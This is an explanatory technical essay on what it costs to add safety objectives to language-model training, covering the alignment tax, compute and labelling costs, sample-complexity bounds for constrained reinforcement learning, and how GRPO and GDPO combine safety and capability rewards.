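# How training efficiency changes the cost of adding safety objectives

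## What it costs to add a safety objective to training

A large language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train these models in stages, and in the later stages they add safety objectives, which are rewards, penalties, constraints or sets of examples meant to make the model behave more safely, for instance by declining to help build a weapon. All of these additions have costs, but the costs differ in kind, and a training method that lowers one may not lower the others. A claim that a method "makes safety cheaper" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which cost the method lowers, and compared with what.

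### From next-token prediction to rewards

A model is first pretrained on an enormous body of text. It learns to predict each next token, and in the process picks up language, general knowledge and some ability to reason. Post-training then turns that general ability into particular behaviour. Its simplest form is supervised fine-tuning, in which people or another model write good answers to a set of prompts and the model being trained learns to reproduce them. A developer who wants safer behaviour can add harmful requests to that set, each paired with a refusal.

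Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. Each complete response or sequence of actions it produces during training is called a rollout. A grader gives each rollout a score, called the reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For code, the grader can be a set of tests. Safety can rarely be tested so simply, so developers often train a reward model, a second network that predicts how a judge would rate the response. For the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with responses, labelled each "safe" or "unsafe", and trained a reward model to tell the two apart.

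A raw score is not enough to steer training, because 0.6 may be excellent on one prompt and poor on another. The algorithm needs a baseline, and a rollout's distance from that baseline is its advantage. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), estimates the baseline with an extra network, typically about as large as the model itself. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek dropped the extra network and introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which samples a group of *G* rollouts for the same prompt and compares each one with the rest:

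$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here *r* is the reward of a rollout and *A* is its advantage. Suppose the model generates four responses to a harmful request, one of which is a refusal, and a refusal earns 1 while compliance earns 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the refusal gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other three gets −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the refusal more probable and those in the other responses less probable. GRPO also clips the update to limit how far one batch can move the probabilities, and subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

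If every rollout in the group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and learning stalls, as *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) points out. This matters for safety training in particular, because a model that already behaves fairly well gives few unsafe answers to learn from. If 2% of answers to a prompt are unsafe and a pass-or-fail grader scores 16 rollouts per prompt, the number DeepSeek used for R1, about 72% of groups will contain no unsafe answer. The developer pays for all 16 rollouts in each of those groups, but the model learns nothing from them. Successes can also be too rare. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people involved in building reinforcement learning tasks for a newsletter published by the research group Epoch AI. Several wanted a model to succeed on a task at least 2–3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 rollouts, before they would train on it.

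The rewards so far have been sparse, meaning that each rollout gets a single score. In GRPO's basic form, every token of the refusal gets the same +1.73, whether it is decisive or filler. A dense reward varies across the steps or tokens of one rollout. *DeepSeekMath* includes a dense variant of GRPO, in which a grader scores each reasoning step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a research post from an AI company, compares sparse reward to learning chess only from wins and losses, and its own dense method to having a teacher grade every move. Supervised fine-tuning is also dense, since every token of the example is a target, but the model learns from text it didn't generate and may never see the situations its own mistakes lead to. Dense feedback carries more information per rollout, but it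 usually requires a step-by-step grader or a stronger teacher model, and running either takes compute.

### Lost capability, or the alignment tax

Adding a safety objective can reduce a model's capability, increase the compute used in training, require fixed work on rules, data and graders, and add overhead each time the model runs. Lost capability has the longest literature, which calls it the "alignment tax" or "safety tax", though the term was broader at first. The EA Forum entry on the term traces it to a 2017 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, about the development time that alignment would add, and a 2020 talk by Paul Christiano. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* still uses the broad sense, which includes developer time, compute and lost performance. It describes one extreme in which there is no tax, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, and another in which alignment destroys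 all of the system's performance.

Experiments have defined the cost of a safety objective more narrowly, as lower benchmark scores. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave models of up to 52 billion parameters a long prompt containing fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two Python coding tests, the prompt lowered the smaller models' scores but noticeably raised those of the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, it lowered scores slightly at every size. A prompt is about the mildest intervention possible because it doesn't change the model itself, and Askell and colleagues cautioned that heavier interventions might still reduce performance.

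Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on human demonstrations, trained a reward model on human rankings, and used PPO to optimise GPT-3 against that reward. People much preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3, but it did worse on several standard tests, including reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and French-to-English translation. Mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning reduced the declines on every dataset without lowering the preference scores. The model then passed GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Strengthening the penalty for drifting from the starting model instead reduced the reward considerably and never fully restored the test scores.

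The size of the tax therefore depended on both how OpenAI trained the model and what it trained the model to do, which is the first reason to think that better training methods could lower it. The InstructGPT numbers are limited evidence about safety training, however, because most of that training taught the model to follow instructions, and in most cases it followed harmful ones too. Later work on refusals has found losses ranging from small to very large. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary safety fine-tuning cut a small reasoning model's average accuracy from 57.8% to as little as 18.5%.

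From here on, "safety tax" means lost capability only. The other three costs respond to different remedies.

### Compute, fixed work and running overhead

A safety objective requires extra training compute, which is easier to measure than its other effects. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second, sustained for a day.) The two stages together used 1.8% as much compute as pretraining, and only part of that went to safety in the narrow sense. Reinforcement learning runs have grown since then. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 with no safety reward, for 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts each, or over five million rollouts, with a length limit that reached 65,536 tokens. Each safety prompt that a developer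 adds to a run like that needs its own group of rollouts, and a reward model has to grade every rollout.

Fixed work is harder to see in a compute budget. Somebody has to decide what the model should refuse, write that down, label examples and check that the grader rewards the right thing. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for a set of some 13,000 prompts and ranked answers for another 33,000. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leads, later guessed in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) that InstructGPT's development cost was roughly 5–20% of GPT-3's. He thought most of that cost was independent of the model's size, so a model ten times larger or smaller would have needed about the same effort. Compared with the 1.8% for compute, his guess suggests that people and code cost more than GPU time, but only weakly, because the two percentages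 have different denominators. The work took about nine months for GPT-3, and by the time of Leike's post OpenAI could do it in three because it could reuse data and code.

Market prices are now available for some of this work, at least on the capability side. In interviews, Barber and Denain heard figures of 200 to 2,000 dollars for a single reinforcement learning task with its grader, and from about 20,000 dollars for a replica website to around 300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. They compare these with an estimate of 2,400 dollars of training compute per task. The interviews were mostly about coding and office work, but if we assume safety tasks cost about the same, building a task accounts for between 8% and 45% of the combined cost of building it and training on it. Cheaper training compute wouldn't reduce that part of the cost. If compute became five times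 cheaper, the total for a task that took 2,000 dollars to build and 2,400 to train on would fall from 4,400 dollars to 2,480, a saving of less than half.

Finally, safety measures can require extra compute after training, each time somebody uses the model. Developers often run a separate classifier that checks conversations for dangerous content, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports the overhead for two generations of these classifiers. The first added 23.7% to the compute needed to serve the model. The second adds about 1%, largely because a check on the model's internal activations, which takes very little compute, now screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifier. A developer who uses less compute for training may have to filter more, and the compute needed for filtering grows with the number of users.

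### The frontier between safety and capability

The Pareto frontier is the set of achievable combinations of safety and capability at which neither can be raised without lowering the other. A model that falls short of the frontier could improve on one without getting worse on the other. The first version of InstructGPT was such a model, if alignment is measured by labellers' preferences, because the pretraining mix recovered capability without lowering labellers' preference for the model's outputs. A measured safety tax therefore combines the capability loss that any method would cause with the loss that a better method would avoid.

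Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, gives the frontier a mathematical form. The starting assumption is that a model represents safety and capability as directions in the space of its internal activations, and that training can shift those activations by a distance of at most *B*. If α is the angle between the two directions, the largest safety gain ΔS available for a given change in capability ΔC is

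$$\Delta S = \Delta C \cos\alpha + \sin\alpha \sqrt{B^2 - \Delta C^2}$$

At a right angle the two goals are independent, and the developer can use the whole budget *B* for safety without changing capability. At larger angles they conflict. At 120 degrees, a developer who holds capability constant can still get a safety gain of 87% of *B*, but getting the remaining 13% reduces capability by half of *B*. (Young describes an angle of zero as an unavoidable trade-off, but in the equation safety and capability rise together at that angle.) Real models may not follow this geometry, but it is plausible that most of the safety gain requires little loss of capability and the last part requires much more. A safety tax is therefore hard to interpret unless the level of safety achieved is also reported.

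### Turning lost points into compute

Comparing the accuracy lost to a safety objective with its other costs requires converting that loss into compute. Leike proposes measuring how much extra compute the safer model needs per task, when it runs, to get back to its old score. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, the safety tax is 100%. If it must write four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, the extra answers come to 30%. Leike's own figure for this case is 40%, which seems to count the first answer too.

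A loss in benchmark score can also be expressed as the extra training compute needed to recover it. In the middle of a benchmark's range, scores tend to rise by a roughly constant number of points each time compute grows tenfold. If a tenfold increase adds *g* points, then recovering a loss of *L* points takes 10^(*L*/*g*) times the compute. For example, if ten times the compute added 5 points, recovering a 1-point loss would take 10^(1/5), or about 1.58, times the compute, an increase of 58%.

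In practice, gaining a point of accuracy has taken less extra compute than that. Denain, in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that a tenfold increase in compute added about 12 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and about 17 on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark. At those rates, one more point takes 21% more compute on GPQA Diamond and 15% more on the MATH problems. The data are quite noisy and come from models that are now old. Fine-tuning gives a similar rate. Thinking Machines Lab reached 60% on a mathematics competition with 400,000 training prompts and estimated by extrapolation that 70% would take about 2 million, which works out to 14 points per tenfold increase in data.

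None of these rates holds across a whole benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models scores as an S-shaped function of a model's underlying capability, flat near 0%, steep in the middle and flat again near 100%. The slope at 95% is about a fifth of the slope at 50%, so losing one point near the top corresponds to roughly five times as much lost capability as losing one point in the middle. A one-point drop from safety training on a nearly saturated benchmark may therefore reflect a large loss of capability.

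### Cheaper training and cheaper safety

Suppose capability training uses 100 units of compute and safety training uses 10. These numbers and the fivefold gains below are invented. Safety training then uses 10 of the 110 units, or 9.1%.

| Case | Capability training | Safety training | Safety's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10 | 9.1% |
| Fivefold gain in both | 20 | 2 | 9.1% |
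| Fivefold gain in safety training only | 100 | 2 | 2.0% |
| Fivefold gain in capability training only | 20 | 10 | 33.3% |

Safety training uses 2 units in both the second and third rows, down from 10, but only in the third is that a decrease relative to capability. In the fourth row, safety training uses as many units as before, but it now takes up a third of the budget because everything else uses fewer units.

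GRPO is a nearly pure example of a shared gain, because dropping PPO's extra network saves memory and compute whether the reward is for a correct proof or for a refusal. Anthropic's two-stage classifier is a safety-only gain. It reduces the overhead of running the safeguard, but not the compute needed to train or serve the underlying model. Most methods are harder to classify. A dense reward, for example, might help a model learn mathematics and safe conduct equally, or it might help more where the sparse signal was weakest.

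The safety tax follows the same logic and can outweigh everything in the table. At the invented rate of 5 points per tenfold increase, recovering a one-point loss takes 58 extra units on a capability budget of 100, nearly six times the 10 units of safety training that caused the loss. A fivefold efficiency gain in all training cuts the 58 units to about 12, but it also cuts capability training to 20 units, so recovery still adds 58%. A fivefold gain in safety training alone does not reduce the capability loss, so the safety total falls only from 68 units to 60. To reduce it much further, the developer would need a method that loses less capability, as the pretraining mix did for InstructGPT.

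For any method intended to make training more efficient, we therefore need to know whether it lowers the absolute cost of reaching a given level of safety, in compute, money, staff time and lost capability. We also need to know whether it lowers that cost relative to the cost of capability, so that a developer gives up less capability to gain more safety.

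## How many extra samples a safety constraint needs in theory

Reinforcement learning theory can predict how many more samples of experience a learner needs to behave well when safety limits are added to an ordinary learning problem. The answer ranges from almost no extra samples to several hundred times as many or more, depending mainly on whether the limits allow small violations.

### Maximising reward under a limit

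Most of this theory uses the Markov decision process. At each step, a learner in one of *S* states takes one of *A* actions, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on the current state and the action. An episode ends after *H* steps. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, the policy is the model itself and an episode is a rollout.

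A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs to each action, for instance 1 for entering a dangerous state and 0 otherwise. The learner then has to solve

$$\max_\pi V(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_i(\pi) \le c_i, \quad i = 1, \dots, N$$

where *V* is the expected total reward of policy π, *C* is the expected total of each cost and *c* is its limit. The usual way to solve this is to fold the limits into the objective, which gives the Lagrangian:

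$$L(\pi, \lambda) = V(\pi) - \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \, (C_i(\pi) - c_i)$$

Each multiplier λ is zero or more and converts a unit of cost into units of reward. With the multipliers fixed, maximising *L* is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. An algorithm can therefore alternate between training a policy for the current multipliers and adjusting them, raising the multiplier of every limit the policy breaks and lowering the others. Safe RLHF applies this idea to language models, with separate networks to score helpfulness and harm.

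The best value of a multiplier is also the constraint's shadow price, which is the reward lost per unit when the limit is tightened slightly. As an invented example, suppose a learner can use any of three policies or pick among them at random. A bold policy earns 10 units of reward and causes 4 harmful outcomes per thousand episodes. A cautious one earns 8 and causes 1, and one that refuses almost everything earns 2 and causes none. With a limit of 4 harmful outcomes per thousand episodes, the learner earns 10. Tightening the limit to 3, then 2, then 1 lowers the reward by two-thirds of a unit each time, because the learner mixes in more of the cautious policy. Tightening it from 1 to 0 lowers the reward by 6 units.

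The growing loss of reward in this example is a general result. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that the best achievable reward is a concave function of how tight the limits are, so each further tightening of the same size loses at least as much reward as the one before. This follows from the same mixing, because at a limit halfway between two others, a learner can do at least as well as the average of the best policies for those two. They also proved that the Lagrangian method reaches the same best reward as the constrained problem, provided some policy meets every limit with room to spare. Fixed weights and explicit limits then trace the same Pareto frontier, although the weight that produces a given limit is hard to guess. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that constrained learning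 is no harder than ordinary learning, apart from the fairly simple task of finding the multipliers.

With a limit of 2 in the example, the best choice is to use the bold policy a third of the time and the cautious one otherwise. No multiplier singles out that mixture, because the bold policy scores higher below 0.67, the cautious one scores higher above it, and the two tie at exactly 0.67. Many algorithms therefore return a random mixture of all the policies they produced during training, rather than a single model. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that developers can't average the parameters of a large model in this way, and uses a fixed penalty instead.

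The objection loses much of its force when training also penalises drift from a reference model, as GRPO does. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, treat a prompt *x* as the state and a whole response *a* as the action. With the drift penalty, each multiplier has exactly one best policy:

$$\pi_\lambda(a \mid x) \propto \pi_0(a \mid x) \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(x,a) + \lambda \, r_2(x,a)}{\eta}\right)$$

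This is the reference model π₀, reweighted to favour responses that score well on the main reward *r*₁ and the safety reward *r*₂. The parameter η sets the strength of the drift penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) starts from the same structure and reduces the choice among all possible policies to a search over one number, λ.

### Why better optimisation leaves the slope alone

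The shadow price depends on the rewards, the environment and the policies available to the learner. A better optimiser moves a model towards the frontier faster but changes none of these. The slope at the frontier depends on how much the objectives conflict.

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) describes the approach to the frontier in terms of gradients, the directions in which a small change to the policy improves each objective fastest. When the task and safety gradients conflict, the method removes from each its component along the other and combines the remainders into a single step. To first order, that step improves both objectives by an amount proportional to sin²ψ, where ψ is the angle between the gradients. This factor is 0.75 at 120 degrees, 0.25 at 150 degrees and 0.03 at 170 degrees.

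When the two gradients are 180 degrees apart, the factor is zero. No small step helps both objectives, so the model is on the frontier, at least locally, and the ratio of the gradients' lengths is the shadow price. The angle between safety and capability was fixed in Young's geometry in the previous section, but here it changes as training proceeds. The avoidable part of the safety tax is whatever the learner can still recover before the gradients point in opposite directions. To lower the shadow price at the frontier itself, a developer would have to change what the model can do. For example, a model that cannot tell a chemistry student from a poisoner has to refuse both or help both, and the ability to tell them apart would probably lower the shadow price.

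### Why ten constraints may cost little more than one

How many samples does it take to get there? HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, studied a learner that knows the reward and every cost but not how its actions lead from state to state. It tries every action in every state equally often in a simulator, estimates the transition probabilities, and picks the best policy under the most favourable model that fits the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, this policy comes within ε of the best reward and exceeds no limit by more than ε, as long as the total number of samples is at least

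$$\frac{256 \, A H^3 S^2}{\varepsilon^2} \, \log\!\left(\frac{12 \, S A H \, (N+2)}{\delta}\right)$$

The number of constraints *N* appears only inside the logarithm because the proof uses a standard tool called the union bound. The learner's estimates of the total reward and the *N* total costs must all be accurate at once. The chance that at least one is badly wrong is no more than the sum of the separate chances. To keep that sum below δ, the proof makes each chance roughly *N* times smaller. This takes only an amount of extra data roughly proportional to log *N*, because large errors become exponentially rarer as samples accumulate. The same samples serve every constraint, since the learner can look up all *N* costs for each observation.

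With 100 states, 10 actions, a horizon of 20 steps and a failure probability of 0.05, the logarithm is 16.5 for one constraint and 17.9 for ten. The bound is therefore about 8% higher with ten constraints than with one, and 21% higher with a hundred.

These percentages compare upper bounds, which are numbers of samples guaranteed to be enough. The number a learner needs may be far lower and may grow differently. With ε set at 0.09, the formula gives about 400 trillion samples for this 100-state problem, so it is clearly no guide to how many samples are needed in absolute terms. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues knew of no lower bounds for constrained problems at the time. They ran experiments on grids of 9 and 25 squares, but each had only one constraint, so the experiments did not test the logarithmic dependence on the number of constraints.

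The bound also contains *S*², where the best bounds for ordinary learning contain *S*. Later proofs removed the extra factor of *S* but lost the logarithmic dependence on the number of constraints. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) proves a bound proportional to both *S* and the number of constraints, or to *S* and the cube of that number if the policy may not violate any constraint. It leaves a logarithmic dependence to future work. *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021) proves a bound that grows with the number of constraints only until there are as many constraints as states. Ten constraints might therefore require 8% more samples than one, or up to ten times as many even when small violations are allowed, and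 these proofs do not establish which.

### What it costs to rule out violations

The guarantee that HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues prove allows violations of up to ε. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, call this relaxed feasibility, and compare it with strict feasibility, where the policy has to meet the limit exactly. For one constraint, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the two sample counts are

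$$\text{relaxed: } \frac{S A H^3}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{strict: } \frac{S A H^5}{\varepsilon^2 \zeta^2}$$

The problems have no fixed end, so *H* here is the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. If small violations are acceptable, the number of samples needed matches the known minimum for learning with no constraint, so the safety constraint requires essentially no extra samples.

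The number of samples needed for strict feasibility depends on ζ, the Slater constant, which measures how far the safest policy's expected cost lies below the limit. Halving ζ quadruples the samples. Since ζ can be at most *H*, it is easier to read as a share of the largest possible total cost. If ζ is 10% of that total, strict feasibility takes about 100 times as many samples as relaxed feasibility, and if it is 5%, about 400 times. Vaswani and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid this growth on the hardest problems, which makes the result much stronger evidence than the 8% figure.

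The factor comes from the shadow price. A learner with imperfect estimates can only be sure of meeting a limit if it aims for a tighter one, with a safety margin Δ at least as large as its estimation error. It can gain that margin by following the safest policy in a fraction Δ/ζ of episodes, which loses at most *H*Δ/ζ of reward. To keep that loss within ε, the margin can be at most εζ/*H*. The learner therefore has to reduce its estimation error by a further factor of *H*/ζ. Because error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, this takes (*H*/ζ)² times as many samples.

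Having a simulator makes little difference. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) study a learner that can reach a state only by acting its way there, and get the same two counts, measured in episodes. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) finds the same 1/ζ² for tasks that run indefinitely, where the limit applies to the average cost per step.

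Sample counts also leave out the computation done between episodes, when Liu, Li and Yang's algorithm repeatedly adjusts the multiplier and solves an ordinary planning problem for each new value. In the strict case, the number of these rounds grows with 1/ζ⁴, so halving the slack ζ multiplies it by sixteen. Each round takes little computation in a small simulated problem, but for a large language model it would require a new training run.

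Safety limits on language models tend to have little slack in this sense. Suppose a developer wants at most 1% of responses to be harmful, and the safest policy causes no harm because it refuses everything. Then ζ is 1% of the maximum, and the strict count is 10,000 times the relaxed one. The real multiplier is probably smaller, because the theorem covers the worst case and rare events are easier to estimate than the worst case. An event with a 1% chance has about a twenty-fifth of the variance of a coin flip.

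Relaxed feasibility lets a model exceed the safety limit by up to ε. If ε is five percentage points, a model that gives harmful responses 6% of the time satisfies the relaxed version of a 1% limit. Cutting ε to a tenth of a point takes about 2,500 times as many samples, because the sample count in the formula grows with 1/ε². A tolerance that is fine for reward can be far too loose for harm, and learning with the relaxed constraint is "as easy as learning without constraints" only if both problems use the same ε.

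### Gathering experience before choosing the objective

A developer rarely knows every safety objective at the start. Reward-free exploration prepares for objectives that come later. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version in which the learner first explores with no reward. For each state and time step, it learns policies that aim only to reach that state at that step. It then collects data by running policies picked at random from this pool. It can ignore states that are almost impossible to reach, since they hardly affect any policy's total reward. Once somebody supplies a reward function, the learner computes a near-optimal policy from the stored data without taking another sample. The guarantee covers any number of reward functions, including ones a designer chooses after seeing earlier results.

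This generality requires *S* times as many samples as learning a single known reward, and Jin and colleagues proved that the factor is unavoidable. With 100 states, exploring once takes about as many samples as 100 separate runs, so on this worst-case count it saves samples only for a developer who expects more than about 100 objectives. Miryoosefi and Jin report that if *N* reward functions are fixed in advance, a learner needs only about log *N* times the samples for one. They also show how to turn any reward-free method into a constrained one by planning with the stored data for a trial set of weights, running one episode to see which limits the policy breaks, and adjusting the weights. The number of extra episodes grows with *H*²/ε² and doesn't depend on the number of states or actions.

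Unrestricted exploration may be dangerous. The algorithm in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) starts from a policy known to be safe and widens the set of policies it tries only as its estimates improve. With high probability, every policy it runs while exploring keeps its expected cost under the limit, and the sample count matches that of unconstrained methods up to constant factors. This would be impossible without the safe starting policy, because a learner with no prior knowledge will sometimes act unsafely.

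Reward-free exploration is a shared gain in the sense of the previous section, since the stored data can be used for new capability objectives as well as new safety ones. It reduces the samples needed for safety relative to capability only if developers mainly keep adding safety objectives. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to save old rollouts and score them again with a new safety grader. This avoids generating new text, but the old rollouts come from an earlier version of the model and contain only the responses it happened to give. The guarantee from Jin and colleagues, however, depends on having visited every state that matters.

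### How much of this carries over to language models

The number of states is the most obvious obstacle. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰ possible texts of ten tokens, and a bound proportional to *S* is useless at that size. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) replaces states with a list of *d* features and obtains bounds that grow with *d*², regardless of the number of states. The strict bound is still (*H*/ζ)² times the relaxed one, which suggests that strictness requires extra samples in large problems too. But the bounds require that the features are known in advance and that rewards, costs and transitions are linear in them, and nobody has such a list for a large language model.

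The theorems also have the unknowns the wrong way round for ordinary text generation. Vaswani and colleagues assume that the learner knows the rewards and costs and has to discover the transitions, on the grounds that rewards are easier to learn. When a language model writes a response, the transition is trivial: the new state is the old text plus one token. What the developer doesn't know is whether the response is harmful. (An agent that browses websites or runs code faces unknown transitions as well.)

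Latham and Moharrami address this directly by learning both rewards from people's comparisons of pairs of responses. No number of comparisons can establish that a model meets an absolute standard, because adding a constant to the safety score of every response to a given prompt changes the average score but leaves all the comparisons the same. The developer has to fix the zero point some other way, for instance with labels of "safe" and "unsafe", or set the limit relative to the reference model. Latham and Moharrami's bound assumes a reward that is linear in known features, and does not automatically cover reward models trained end to end as neural networks. If the true reward doesn't fit the assumed form, some error may remain however many comparisons the developer collects.

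All of these limits apply to averages. If one harmful topic made up 1% of prompts, a model could meet a 1% limit while helping with every request on that topic and refusing all other harmful requests. An attacker who found the topic would succeed every time. Latham and Moharrami state that their guarantee doesn't hold for each prompt or response, or after the mix of prompts changes. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues similarly warn that even a short time in a bad state may be unacceptable for a power grid. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* rejects a limit on every single response because training would then focus on the worst violation and become brittle. A low sample count for an average limit is weak evidence about how many samples it takes to prevent rare, severe failures.

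Finally, the theorems count only samples of experience and assume that each sample comes with a safety signal for every constraint. Ten constraints can therefore share the same data for perhaps 8% more samples. In practice, a developer has to build a grader for each constraint, or one that can judge several, and run it on every rollout. If each constraint needs its own labels, the labelling grows in proportion to *N* rather than to its logarithm. DeepSeek used 106,000 labels for R1's single safety distinction. At that rate, nine more distinctions would take another 954,000 labels, however few extra rollouts the training run needed.

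## Combining a safety reward with other rewards in one run

When a developer trains a model for safety and capability in the same run, each rollout gets several scores, such as one for correctness and one for avoiding harm. GRPO and PPO need a single advantage for each rollout or token, so the developer has to merge the scores. Most ways of merging them lose information that took compute and labels to collect.

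### Fixed weights and adaptive multipliers

The simplest option is a weighted sum, such as the task reward minus a fixed multiple of the harm. The weight is hard to choose, and it sets no limit on harm. *SafeDojo* (2026), a paper on training robots, points out that a rollout that exceeds the safety limit can still get a higher total reward than one that stays within it, if its task reward is high enough.

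Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, replaced the fixed weight with a Lagrange multiplier that adapts during training. They started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. Crowdworkers labelled each answer safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The labels were needed to set the cost model's zero point, the boundary between safe and unsafe answers, because rankings only show which of two answers is less harmful. After three rounds of training, harmful answers to their test prompts had dropped from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the model more helpful.

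The comparison runs used seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adaptive multiplier. In theory, fixed weights and explicit limits can reach the same best trade-offs between objectives, so the gap probably reflects how training progressed rather than a difference in which trade-offs were possible. The adaptive multiplier more clearly saves compute, because one run replaces a search over weights. Testing seven values per reward takes seven runs for one added reward and 49 for two.

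An adaptive multiplier still controls safety fairly loosely. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to be safe, but settled for a limit on the average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its constraint. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, says that Lagrangian methods often oscillate or satisfy constraints only weakly.

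### What GRPO loses when it normalises a sum

GRPO adds its own problem because it rescales rewards within each group. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, illustrates this with two rollouts and two pass-or-fail rewards. In one group, the first rollout fails both tests and the second passes one, for totals of 0 and 1. In another group, the second rollout passes both, for totals of 0 and 2. GRPO's normalisation gives both groups advantages of −0.707 and +0.707. If the tests are for correctness and safety, a response that is correct and safe gets no more reinforcement than one that is only correct.

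Their remedy, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward separately and then adds the results:

$$A_j = \sum_k w_k \, \frac{r_{k,j} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

Here *r* is the score of rollout *j* on reward *k*, and *w* is the weight of that reward. In the first group only one reward varies, so the advantages stay at ±0.707. In the second both vary, and the advantages become ±1.414. A further normalisation over the whole batch keeps the scale from growing as the developer adds rewards, without changing the two-to-one ratio. (These numbers use the sample standard deviation. The population version in the earlier GRPO example would give ±1 and ±2.)

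*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), an Apple paper on image captioning, proved that GRPO can't distinguish two combinations of rewards with the same total, even when the rewards are continuous scores rather than pass-or-fail.

Separate normalisation recovers only part of the information. If one rollout is correct but unsafe and the other is safe but wrong, each rollout's two normalised rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens with three rollouts if two pass only the first test and one passes only the second, although Liu and colleagues give that case as one where GDPO helps. Safety and capability conflict most directly in these groups, and rescaling the rewards cannot determine which should take priority.

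GDPO also gives a rare safety violation more weight. Suppose 8 of 16 rollouts are correct and 15 are safe. The standard deviation is 0.5 for correctness and 0.24 for safety, so in a plain sum safety has about half the influence of correctness. GDPO normalises each reward separately, which gives them equal influence, and the one unsafe rollout gets −3.87 from the safety reward alone. If half the rollouts were unsafe, each would get only −1, which two other rewards could easily outweigh. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains caregiver agents with five rewards, notes this weakness in GDPO, under which a rollout with a safety violation can still have a positive total advantage.

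*RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that rescaling a reward that hardly varies amplifies noise in the update, because it divides by a small standard deviation. Two harmless answers with safety scores of 0.97 and 0.98 would be rescaled to -0.707 and 0.707, the same values they would get if one were safe and the other dangerous.

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool use, mathematics and programming, but none of the experiments included a safety reward. On tool use, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and used the right format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. The mathematics experiments rewarded correct answers and responses that stayed within 4,000 tokens. The table gives results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

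| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Answers over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
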